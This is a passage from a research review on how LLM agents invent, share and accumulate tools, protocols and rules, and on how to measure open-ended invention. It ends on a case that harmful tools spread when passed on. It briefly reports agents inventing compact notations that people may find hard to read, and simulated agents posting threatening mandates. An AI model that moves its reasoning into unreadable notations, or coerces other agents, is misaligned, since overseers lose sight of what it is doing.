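The comparison is fair evidence that agents reuse and extend one another's notes, but weak evidence that they gain much by it. Because the notes are static text, agents can use them to share where food is or propose rules for dividing it, but not to store or move it. The researchers suggest adding programs that act on the world as a next step.

### Passing on working programs

Agashe and colleagues tested whether a working tool helps an agent that did not make it. They took the repository that Agent S4 had evolved with Qwen3.8-27B and gave it, unchanged, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. On the 92 tasks outside the validation set, Luna's successes rose from 16 (17.39 per cent) to 18 (19.57 per cent), a difference too small to rule out chance. With the same repository, Qwen had completed seven more tasks than it did with code alone. Luna may have gained less because the meta-agent had designed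 the tools around Qwen's mistakes, and Luna may make different ones. Luna also only used the tools and did not revise them.

In genetic evolution, an individual inherits from one or two parents, but Borg and colleagues point out that culture can come from any number of others, including contemporaries. Many systems in which agents rewrite their own code follow the genetic pattern. An agent produces a modified copy of itself, which produces another, and a tool that appears on one branch never reaches the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the branches share with each other.

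Their agents are coding programs built around a language model, and an archive keeps every working version. At each iteration, the system selects two parents from the archive by the score

score = α·√nov

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves. The novelty, nov, is its average distance from the four agents in the archive that solve the most similar sets of tasks. For example, an agent that solves 60 per cent of the tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. An agent that solves only 50 per cent but has a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it ranks higher.

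The two parents then pool their records, which include the changes each has made to its own code, its attempt at a task it failed, the log of the tools it called, and the result. Each parent reads the whole pool and writes a new version of itself, so it can adopt a tool that the other invented. For comparison, Weng and colleagues ran a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier self-improving agent. In the comparison system, each agent sees only its own records. It used one parent at a time and ran for twice as many iterations, so both methods produced the same number of agents at a similar cost.

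The best agent from the sharing system solved 71.0 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 56.7 per cent for the best agent from the isolated branches. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the scores were 88.3 and 68.3 per cent.

The history of individual tools shows more clearly that sharing them made a difference. Weng and colleagues traced nine important additions to the agents' tools. The best agent from the sharing system had eight of them, five of which came from different parents. The best agent from the isolated branches had only five. It had no way to get the other four, which other branches had already invented. This is the strongest evidence in this section that agents can accumulate working tools from several makers.

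Sharing also helped with repairs. The researchers put a bug into one agent's code and paired it with a healthy agent. On average, the buggy agent repaired itself in 1.4 iterations, while an agent working alone took 5. The best agent also did better than the starting version when the researchers replaced its language model with others from the GPT and Claude series, so its tools did not depend on one particular model.

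Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues report that the best sharing agent drew on 17 ancestors and the best isolated agent on 9, but an agent that reads the records of two parents at every step will naturally collect more ancestors. Weng and colleagues also chose the nine tools themselves. The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. An agent that attempts each of the full benchmark's 500 tasks once cannot score 56.7 per cent, because each task is worth 0.2 points. An agent that solves 34 of 60 tasks would get that score, and the two smaller sets that agents had to get through first contain 60 tasks in total. The fifth-best agents from each system are probably easier to compare. The one from the sharing system scored 58.3 per cent and the one from the isolated system 45.0 per cent, which would be 35 and 27 tasks out of 60, so the sharing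 system still did much better.

Pooling gives an agent other agents' tools and also shows it how those agents failed at tasks. The experiment does not separate these two benefits. A further experiment could do so by having one group share only its tools and another only its records of failure.

### Libraries that agents hardly reuse

A library of tools can grow even if no agent uses them. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in two systems whose designers had credited reusable tools for their good results. One of them, LEGO-Prover, turns ordinary mathematical proofs into formal ones that a computer can check. As it works, it stores lemmas, which are small proved results that may help with later proofs. It had learned more than 20,000 lemmas and consulted 1,233 of them in the final step of solving a problem, but only one appeared word for word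 in two solutions.

The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve mathematical word problems. Its final libraries contained 15 functions. Two of these, one that tests for perfect squares and one that tests for primes, were successfully reused a total of three times in 3,201 questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then stopped TroVE from using its library but let it make the same number of attempts at each question. It did better without the library on three of the four subjects they tested. They attribute the original gains largely to making many attempts and choosing the most common answer.

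A lemma might still help the model as an example to adapt, even if the model never copies it. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, checked this by running LEGO-Prover with three newer models and measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in the proofs. The models did use the lemmas. With GPT-4o-mini, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained an exact copy of a lemma from the library, and others contained altered versions. But a lemma that helped with one problem hardly ever helped with a second. Retrieved lemmas were no more likely than unretrieved ones to resemble parts of two different solutions.

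LEGO-Prover had seemed better than a simpler method without a library because both were allowed the same number of attempts, even though each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much. In one test with GPT-4o, with 50 attempts each, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent of the problems and the simpler method solved 23.1 per cent. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cut LEGO-Prover to nine attempts, so that both methods cost the same, it solved 23.8 per cent.

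Differences between the tasks seem to explain why these results contrast with the success of the tools at Amazon and in Cai and colleagues' experiment. Those tools were used repeatedly on the same few kinds of problem, whereas competition problems in mathematics have much less in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that their word problems were too varied for a library to help, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the problems had in common. That would fit Winters and Charbonneau's view that tools depend on needs. The models in these tests were also much weaker than today's, and stronger ones may find more opportunities for reuse.

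### Groups that share too much

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) studied whether it is best for every agent to see everything the others make. It used Little Alchemy 2, a game with 720 items in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Six copies of one language model played at the same time, and each could see what its neighbours had made. In a fully connected group, all six were neighbours. In the other kind of group, the agents worked in three pairs and sometimes visited another pair.

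The groups of pairs discovered more. Nisioti and colleagues explain this with the example of wool, which an agent makes by combining scissors with a sheep. Scissors and sheep each lie at the end of a separate series of inventions. When one agent in a fully connected group makes progress towards scissors, the others follow, so nobody is left to work towards the sheep. Separate pairs can follow both paths, and an agent that visits another pair can then bring the results together. In Borg and colleagues' terms, full connection makes a culture tall before it is wide enough to have anything to combine.

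However, the pairs won only on the assumption that agents copy their neighbours perfectly. In practice, the agents often took some time to make an item that a neighbour had already made. Without that assumption, the experiment does not show that partial connection helps, or even that working in a group does. Agents working alone explored no better than a player that combined items at random.

Experiments with people have had similar results. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews some in which chains of participants made paper aeroplanes or baskets and passed them on. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk to one another, and in groups that were larger or only partly connected. Participants did not need to understand why a design worked, as long as they copied the successful ones. Agents may likewise be able to reuse tools made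 by a more capable model without understanding why they work.

Most of the systems described above connect their agents only partly. An agent in *TerraLingua* can read only the artifacts it comes across, and each agent in Weng and colleagues' experiment shares with one other at a time, though its partner can change between iterations. Weng and colleagues' result therefore supports some sharing over none, but we can't tell from it whether sharing among all the agents would have been better still.

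### Libraries that grow too large

Accumulation can also slow itself down, because as a culture's knowledge grows, each newcomer has to learn more before adding to it. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* uses mathematical models to study this limit in people.

An agent needs to know that a tool exists before it can build on it. Usually, a description of each tool is put into the language model's prompt. As the library grows, the descriptions take up more of the prompt and the model has more chances to pick the wrong tool. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a model with nine billion parameters by increasing the number of tools from 30 to 240 while keeping the tasks the same. Accuracy fell to 34.5 per cent when the model was given every tool, but stayed at or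 above 53.8 per cent when it was given only a short list chosen for the type of task.

To choose the list, they measure how much the model relied on each tool in earlier requests. They keep the model's answer fixed, remove the tool's output from the record, and calculate how much less likely the answer becomes:

I(s) = L(y | h) − L(y | h without s)

Here y is the answer, h is the record of the request, and L is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer. If L is −0.2 with the output of a currency converter and −0.9 without it, the converter's contribution is 0.7. A weather tool whose removal leaves L at −0.2 contributed nothing. The method averages these contributions over many requests of the same type and keeps the tools with the highest averages.

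On a test with 15 tools, eight of them distractors, the method kept between 2.8 and 6.8 tools on average. All eight models tested scored higher with the short list than with all 15 tools, by 3.8 to 25 percentage points. Choosing tools by matching their descriptions to the request, as many libraries do, worked badly. The nine-billion-parameter model scored 50.9 per cent with every tool and 65.2 per cent with the short list, but only 24.9 per cent with tools chosen by a standard keyword search. One likely reason is that many of the tasks need a chain of tools, and the request does not mention the ones in the middle.

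Zhang and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with long lists. Another remedy is to let the agent look up functions itself, as in Agent S4. This keeps 118 descriptions out of the prompt, but it works only if the agent initiates the lookup.

An agent can pass on a short list of tools as well as the tools themselves, and Zhang and colleagues found that a list made for one model often works for others. The second model does not have to repeat the search, but it sees only the tools that were useful to the first. A tool can earn a score only on requests for which it was available, so a newly invented tool has no score and must be tried before it can get onto the list. The full library still contains the tool, but an agent that works from the short list may never discover it.

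## Whether agents can invent the means of dealing with one another

The tools in a library mostly help an agent act on files, programs and websites. Agents that share a world also have to deal with one another, and they can use tools for that too, such as a shared board, a message format, a contract or a rule. If agents can invent such tools, they can find new ways of working together. Otherwise, people will have to design each one for them.

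### Boards that divide up the work

Researchers who studied groups of interacting programs worked on this question long before language models. Omicini, Ricci and Viroli (2008), in *Artifacts in the A&A meta-model for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents, which pursue goals, from artifacts, which react when agents use them. Engineers, rather than agents, usually build these artifacts. *Coordination Artifacts* (Ricci and Viroli, 2005) deals with artifacts that coordinate agents. Traffic lights are an everyday example, because they contain the rule about who goes first and drivers don't have to negotiate.

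A coordination artifact has a set of operations that agents can perform on it, instructions for using them, and a rule for how it responds. Suppose a board lists two jobs, checking the invoices and checking the deliveries. If the board is only text, two agents may read it at the same moment and both start on the invoices. A better board offers an operation called "take", which gives an agent a job and removes it from the board in a single step. If two agents try to take the invoices, the first request succeeds and the other agent has to choose the deliveries, so they avoid double work without exchanging a message.

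The board can also put jobs in order. Ricci and Viroli give a short program that posts a third job, such as writing a report, only when the results of the first two have come in. The agents don't need to know the overall plan.

Even something this simple leaves room for invention. If an agent takes a job and then crashes, the job is lost, so another agent might add a rule that returns unfinished jobs to the board after an hour. Ricci and Viroli wanted both agents and engineers to be able to change an artifact while it was in use, but in their examples people wrote the rules.

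### Protocols that agents write for themselves

A protocol is a set of rules for what messages contain and when to send them. People designed the early protocols for agents. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) traces these to a language called KQML in the early 1990s. Agents built on language models can do without a protocol, because they can write to each other in English. But English is ambiguous, and running a large model for every message is expensive.

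Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, let agents start in English and write a protocol once they have a reason to. They called the system Agora. In their first demonstration, an agent called Alice manages bookings for guided tours in London and asks another agent, Bob, for weather forecasts. It went as follows:

1. Alice asked for a forecast in English, and Bob answered in English. Each used a language model.
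2. As the cost of these exchanges grew, Alice looked for a suitable protocol that Bob already supported. There was none, so the two agents negotiated one.
3. They agreed that Alice would send a place and a date, and that Bob would return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four words for the weather.
4. They recorded this in a plain-text protocol document. A hash, a short code computed from the text, identifies the document, so no central authority has to name it.
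5. Each agent wrote a routine, an ordinary program that handles its side of the exchange. Later messages carry the hash, which tells the receiver which routine to run. If a routine fails, the agents can go back to English.

Other agents can download the document, check that it matches the hash, and write their own routines. If Bob became unavailable, Alice could use the same protocol with another weather service, even one built on a different model. This is tool passing, although the agents pass on a description from which each builds its own tool.

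Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost 4.3 US cents, while an exchange in English cost 2 cents on average. The protocol therefore paid for itself by the third exchange. In a second demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis and food delivery. The total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used only English. The agents called their language models less often as the number of shared protocols grew.

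These 2024 demonstrations used prices from that year and compared Agora only with English. A protocol written by people might have been just as cheap to run, in which case the saving over existing practice would be the programmers' time. The researchers also assigned each service its role and told the agents where to find one another. The agents worked out for themselves what to put in their messages, but many programmers would have designed much the same weather format.

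More recent work departs further from familiar formats. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, asked copies of a language model to invent compact notations for reasoning, each with its own symbols, grammar and rules of use. Over five generations, their system kept the notations that led to correct answers in few tokens, and had the model revise and combine them. For each new question, the model chose one or more notations from the shared pool.

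On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the larger of two Qwen3 models used an average of 206 tokens per answer instead of 845 and was just as accurate. On harder competition problems, it used less than half as many tokens, but its accuracy fell from 46.8 to 45.2 per cent. These counts exclude the description of each notation, which adds 500 to 2,000 tokens to the prompt. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the notations may be hard for people to read.

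A model can also design a protocol for others to use. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes LMAC, a system in which a language model works out what a group of agents should tell one another. The model keeps revising the protocol so that each agent can reconstruct the overall situation from the messages it receives.

### Mandates and manifestos

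The agents in these experiments shared an interest in communicating efficiently. In *TerraLingua*, where agents compete for food and leave notes for one another, some tried to make rules that others did not want.

Late in one run, at step 2603, an agent left a "command beacon" that ordered everyone to report to a particular grid cell. At step 2612, a "command mandate" named a second meeting place and threatened "immediate action" against anyone who stayed away. A manifesto at step 2664 encouraged agents to pursue their own goals and collaborate freely. Two more texts developed the idea, and at step 2707 a "final" manifesto declared that "Mandates are outdated". At step 2790, a new mandate threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

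No agent lives longer than 100 steps, so every agent alive when the beacon appeared had died before the last mandate. The dispute lasted longer than any agent that could have started it, probably because the texts preserved it. The dispute also resembles the sequence of the door, the key and the lock pick, since the mandates created a need for the manifestos.

But the texts do not show whether anyone obeyed. In *TerraLingua*, a mandate was only a note that could not force agents to obey, and its threats mattered only if agents carried them out. Some agents described devices that they could not build. One note announced an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 units of energy, although nothing in that world could be activated. The Claude model that judged novelty gave the note 4 out of 5.

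Agents did not need lasting notes to make rules. The analysis found the most norms per community in INERT, the version in which agents could not read artifacts, so the agents there must have spread their norms by talking. *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms did not last, because nobody could look them up later.

### Laws that run as programs

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents make laws that take effect automatically. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round, and an agent that runs out of fish and savings drops out. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. After fishing, the agents talk and can propose laws as short Python programs. Software tests each law on a copy of the world, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority runs in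 every later round.

When fish were plentiful and the agents could make laws, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 when the agents could talk but not make laws. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

In the harshest version, the lake eventually produced only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Self-government hardly helped, and only one run in 40 avoided starvation. The agents often proposed a remedy, laws to exile members, but these seldom passed. Across all three versions of the fishery, only 1.6 per cent of proposed exile laws passed if the test named who would have to leave.

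Small changes in how a law was presented had a large effect on how agents voted. Rehm took an exile law from one run and asked agents to vote on variants of it. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the test named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the exile would happen only in a later crisis. Most voters in the second case mentioned the exile in their reasons, so they had not overlooked it.

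Some groups found a gentler solution when they had more resources. Rehm gave some groups a treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute only by passing a law. In the harshest version, 11 of the 40 groups with a treasury avoided starvation, and 10 of those 11 kept all five members.

An agent that writes a better file editor can use it at once, but a law is useless until enough others accept it. In this experiment, agents found it harder to win votes for laws than to write them.

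### Invention or recall

Language models are trained on many mandates and manifestos, so the texts in *TerraLingua* may come more from human politics than from events on the grid. The laws in the fishery were also familiar. Catch limits made up 46.6 per cent of the proposals, welfare payments 29.5 per cent and exile 21.4 per cent. These closely match what Rehm allowed laws to change, which included catch limits, savings and membership. The agents adapted known institutions to a particular crisis, but neither experiment is good evidence that they can invent a new kind of institution.

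Researchers have debated this problem in a simpler case, the naming game. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks a word from a list. They receive a reward if their words match and a penalty if they don't. Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of language models settle on a shared word without a leader, as simulated human populations do. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that this result can't be distinguished from recall. The game is well known, so a model that recognises it may reproduce the expected outcome from its training data.

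*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that knowing the game is not enough, because agents have to adapt to one another's choices as they play. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), populations of such agents can develop collective biases that no single agent shows. This supports the reply, since a preference absent from each agent alone must come partly from their interaction. However, the agents only chose words from a list, which is much simpler than inventing an institution.

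Pei and colleagues note that the models already knew mathematical symbols and common abbreviations, and claim only that the models produced and selected the particular notation systems. Human inventors also work with existing parts, as Arthur emphasises in his account of technology, so borrowed material does not rule out invention. A harder test would be a problem that human groups have never had to solve, such as how to hold a fair vote when a voter can copy itself.

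### How a poor protocol can become locked in

A file editor's usefulness to an agent doesn't depend on how many others use it, but a protocol is useless to an agent whose partners don't know it and becomes more valuable with each one that adopts it. A group can therefore get stuck with a poor protocol even when everyone knows of a better one.

Suppose ten agents all use an old message format, and each deals with the other nine. An exchange gives each agent 2 points if both use the old format, 3 if both use a new one, and 0 if their formats differ. If k of the other agents use the new format, an agent scores 2(9 − k) by keeping the old one and 3k by switching.

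| Others using the new format | Points for keeping the old format | Points for switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 9 | 0 | 27 |

Everyone would earn 27 points instead of 18 if they all switched, but the first agent to switch would earn nothing. An agent gains by switching only when at least four others have already done it. The old format can therefore survive simply because it came first.

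The trap is much weaker if agents can support both formats. Suppose that doing so lowers an agent's score by half a point, and that two agents that know both formats use the new one. The first agent to learn the new format drops only from 18 points to 17.5. When a second agent learns it, both rise to 18.5, because their exchange with each other is now worth 3 points. Agora works this way. An agent can keep many protocols, and writing a routine costs a few cents, so two agents can improve how they communicate without waiting for the rest.

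More than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, a protocol for agents that delegate tasks to one another. Because A2A does not check whether agents negotiate sensibly, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that their habits, even bad ones, could become standard practice.

Rules that apply to a whole group are harder to replace one pair at a time. If a catch limit is meant to protect a lake, the five agents fishing there cannot follow two different limits. A vote can help because it changes the rule for everyone at once, but Rehm's agents often voted against laws that might have saved the group.

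Keeping the wrong rules can do a group of agents serious harm. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only the rules alters the outcome of simulations about as much as large differences between families of models. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) modelled groups of agents on seven historical governments and gave them the same tasks. The best arrangement depended on the language model. With MiniMax M2.5, a system based on Tang China, in which one office reviews plans before six ministries carry them out, had a success rate of 88.2 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same system's success rate was only 27.2 per cent, while a looser system based on Edo Japan reached 87.7 per cent. A group using the Tang rules would therefore have done much worse after switching from MiniMax to Gemini, unless it could also agree to change its rules.

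## How to tell whether invention is continuing or levelling off

Strong open-endedness means that novelty never levels off. No experiment can establish this, because every experiment ends, and a system still inventing on the last day might have stopped the day after. It is also hard to tell whether a pause is permanent. A group of agents that has used the same message format for months may be stuck with it for good or may be about to replace it, and nobody can tell which from the record so far.

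Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something new to that observer. They concede that to check this "we should wait forever", so they suggest counting the new goals that an agent discovers and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the total keeps growing, even as slowly as a logarithm, but not if it approaches a constant.

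Extrapolation can easily go wrong. Suppose one system has found 10·log₂(1 + t/100) kinds of tool after t steps, and another has found 45t/(t + 350).

| Steps | Kinds found by the first system | Kinds found by the second system |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 20 | 21 |
| 700 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,500 | 40 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 45 |

After 700 steps the two records are almost identical, but the first system will go on forever and the second will never get past 45. Stopping early can also lead to the opposite mistake, because growth in the TAP equation looks unremarkable for a long time before it explodes.

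A longer run does not help show whether invention is continuing if the observer accepts the wrong things as new. Sigaud and colleagues admit that a naive observer would call an agent open-ended for counting upwards from 1, and such an observer would say the same of a machine that prints random text.

### Tools that an observer can learn to predict

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, exclude such cases by having the observer make predictions. The system produces a series of artifacts. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts artifact number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions, where E stands for the average over chance:

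Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A series of artifacts is novel if, given what the observer knows now, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. It is learnable if each artifact the observer sees makes the later ones easier to predict. Whether a series meets these conditions depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of aircraft designs, and an alien who knew everything about flight would find none of them new, but a student of engineering might find the series both novel and learnable.

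The conditions give different results for different streams of tools. A machine that writes programs by picking characters at random, for example, produces a stream that fails the novelty condition. Every program is new, but the hundredth from now is no harder to predict than the next one. The observer can learn only how often each character appears.

Now take an endless stream of small variants of one tool, a function that adds a fixed number to its input. If version 1 adds 1, version 2 adds 2 and so on, the observer soon predicts every version exactly, and the stream again fails. But suppose a coin toss decides whether each version's number is one higher or one lower than the last. The best prediction for any later version is then the current number, and the expected squared error equals the number of steps from the current version to the predicted one. After version 10, that error is 10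 for version 20 and 90 for version 100. After version 15, it is 5 for version 20. The error is larger for later versions and shrinks as the observer sees more of the stream, so the stream meets both conditions forever, although no version is an advance on the last.

Hughes and colleagues address this by letting the observer choose which features to predict, as long as the observer chooses before seeing the system. An observer who predicts what each tool does, and ignores the number, would find all the versions alike. The definition therefore works for tools only if the observer chooses the right features.

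The definition should count a growing toolkit as open-ended. Someone who has seen only a door might think of a key but probably not a lock pick, which is much easier to imagine once keys exist. If later tools keep depending on longer series of earlier ones, the toolkit is both novel and learnable. Learnability is a strict condition, though, because a single misleading tool that made later ones harder to predict would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version that allows such setbacks if they are rare.

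The observer must also be able to keep understanding the new tools. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles who eventually forgets what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule. A toolkit could likewise stop being open-ended for people while remaining open-ended for agents with better memories.

Hughes and colleagues judge the open-endedness of finite runs relative to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to play games in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended with a horizon of about one month.

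### Novelty without new abilities

A process can keep producing new things without making its agents more capable. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that faces an endless range of mazes while its memory grows to cope with them. The process would score highly for novelty, but the agent could still only solve mazes. Measures that count solved tasks have the same problem. ANNECS, for example, counts the tasks on which an agent has improved, so the count would keep rising if the agent struggled with each new maze before solving it.

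Zhu and Van Roy make the same objection to the definitions by Hughes and Sigaud and their colleagues, and propose to measure useful information instead. In a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses an action for a reward, let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and A for the chosen action. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A that earn at least ρ on average

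where I(θ; A) is the mutual information, the amount that the choice of action reflects about the environment. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to the number of choices it has made.

Suppose an agent has a library of 1,024 tools and must find the best one. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out any tool, so the agent can never use more than ten bits of information, however much it learns about the others. With infinitely many tools whose payoffs are independent, the limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of attempts, reaching about 20 bits after a million attempts and 40 after a trillion. Because trying one tool reveals nothing about the rest, this growth is too slow to count as open-ended, even if the payoffs have no upper limit.

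Zhu and Van Roy also construct a bandit problem that is open-ended. It amounts to an endless row of switches, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch changes the reward by a fixed amount, which is negative for about five switches in six, so the agent has to learn which ones help. What it learns accumulates, since each good switch adds to the reward from the others. An agent that considers only the first M switches can use at most M bits of information. An agent that considers all of them at once turns on too many bad ones, so the successful agent gradually increases the number it considers. A variant in which the reward is always 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so open-endedness does not require unlimited rewards either.

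This definition comes closest to what Jiang and colleagues want, because it counts information only if it improves the reward. It is also stricter than Sigaud and colleagues' rule for extrapolation, which accepts logarithmic growth. But so far it covers only bandit problems, where actions do not change the environment, whereas agents in a world of detached conditional things make tools in order to change it.

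### What a record of tools would have to show

These definitions suggest that if invention is continuing, the record should show new kinds of tool as well as extensions of existing ones, deep lineages, tools used by agents other than their makers, and solutions to problems that agents could not solve before. Each of these signs can mislead, even when all of them are present. *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020) discusses a simple evolving program that its designer, Hintze, claimed met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. *The MODES Toolbox* measures change, novelty, complexity and ecology separately, which at least shows when one rises without the others.

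New kinds of tool matter because agents can go on extending existing tools forever, as with the adding function. Sigaud and colleagues make a similar distinction between sampling new goals from one goal space and also generating new spaces. In Agashe and colleagues' main run, extensions outnumbered new interfaces by about ten to one. But counting kinds can mislead, because splitting one module into two raises the count without adding an ability.

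Many automated measures have a related problem because they convert texts into lists of numbers and treat the distance between the lists as novelty. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) warns that this can mistake a superficial difference for a new algorithm. Its remedy is to have a language model summarise each program before the comparison, so that coding style matters less. Measures that rely on categories fixed in advance can instead miss real novelty. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out that one established method tracks the persistence of components that researchers chose beforehand, and so misses old components that acquire new functions.

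Deep lineages are evidence that agents build on earlier work, but repeated versions of a single tool also deepen a lineage. The adding function would have a depth of 999 after a thousand versions. It is also hard to establish whether earlier work influenced later work, and *TerraLingua* relied on a language model to infer this. A better check is to remove an early tool and see whether agents can still reach the later one with the same effort. Arthur and Polak did this when they took the full adder off their list of needs.

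A tool that other agents use probably has some value, but they may use it only because it comes first in a list or because their partners use it, as with an outdated message format. To check, researchers would need to compare how well agents do with and without the tool. Lack of use doesn't show that a tool is worthless, since it may later become part of a valuable one.

The most direct answer to Jiang and colleagues is to test whether new tools let agents solve new problems. Sigaud and colleagues describe a method by Cartoni and Baldassarre in which an agent first explores an environment without assigned tasks and then faces tasks drawn at random from it. A similar test could give the same agent unfamiliar problems with and without the latest tools. The problems would have to differ in kind, because otherwise a series of new mazes would count as new problems. A fixed set of problems can't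 measure further progress once agents solve all of them, and it leaves out problems that nobody has thought of yet.

### An experiment that could separate the views

An experiment to settle the question needs a world where agents can leave behind working programs, not only notes. All runs would start with the same problems, and agents would earn computing time by solving them. Agents could also set problems for one another and reward solutions, because otherwise one tool could never make another worth inventing. The researchers would then vary three things: whether tools last or disappear after a short time, whether all agents or only the maker can use them, and whether new kinds of problem keep being added by the researchers. This gives eight versions of the experiment, of which five are the most informative.

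| Tools last | Others can use them | Researchers add problems | What it would mean if new kinds kept appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Shared, lasting tools create enough new needs by themselves |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Invention continues when needs also come from outside |
| No | Yes | Yes | Growing needs are enough without lasting tools |
| Yes | No | Yes | Agents do not need one another's tools |
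| No | No | No | The measure is probably counting noise |

The top row matters most because Lehman and colleagues would expect invention to continue there, while Winters and Charbonneau's model suggests it would usually stall.

If invention levelled off in the top row, the agents might no longer need new tools, or they might be too weak to find the next one. The researchers could find out by giving some of the stalled runs new problems and others a stronger language model. If invention resumed only in the runs with new problems, that would suggest the agents had lacked a need for new tools, whereas a recovery only with the stronger model would suggest they had lacked the ability to invent them.

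The main result would be the number of new kinds of tool per thousand attempts at making one, tracked throughout each run. Counting per attempt keeps a version from looking inventive merely because its agents make more tools. Judges should sort the tools into kinds without knowing when, or in which version, an agent made them, so that they cannot apply a stricter standard to tools made later in a run. The researchers would then restore the dates and count the first appearance of each kind.

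Researchers should wait until the runs are over to sort the tools into categories, because categories chosen at the start could miss the most original tools. Stepney and Hickinbotham argue in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) that an open-ended system eventually outgrows any measure based on the current model of its behaviour. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on mechanisms instead of trying to quantify open-endedness. This experiment would do some of both, by switching possible mechanisms on and off and trying to measure the effect on open-endedness.

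People would also have to stay out of the runs, or the researchers would have to record everything people contribute. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,076 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that human users configure and steer. Over several weeks, each agent's posts generally became less varied and more like other agents' posts, but a minority of agents stayed highly novel. In interviews and a survey, users of the novel agents said they supplied varied material and changed it when the output became repetitive. The study is observational and measures posts, not tools, but it shows that novelty that seems to come from agents could easily come from their users.

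The length and size of the runs matter as much as their design. *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) ties one type of open-ended evolution to complexity that can keep growing as a system is scaled up. The researchers could therefore repeat each version with twice as many agents and twice the computing time, then double both again. If the plateau rose each time, the size of the system was probably limiting invention. If the plateau stayed the same, more resources would not help. If no plateau appeared, the system would have shown open-endedness only up to the length of its longest run.

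## The case that harm builds up as tools are passed on

Agents that can pass on useful tools can also pass on harmful ones. A count of new kinds of tool would include a program that steals passwords, and a deep lineage might consist of twenty tools that all repeat the same mistake. Some researchers argue that passing tools on makes such harm worse than if every agent worked alone.

Suppose an agent needs to unpack a compressed archive. It writes a function that puts each file wherever the archive specifies. This is harmless if a colleague made the archive, but a hostile archive could overwrite important system files. If the agent discards the function after the task, the flaw never matters. If it adds the function to a library, other agents can use it after the maker has gone, when the maker can't notice that an archive came from a stranger. Those agents never saw the original task, so they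 don't know that the maker had only trusted archives in mind. One of them may extend the function to download archives from the web, a use that nobody reviewed.

### The capability ratchet

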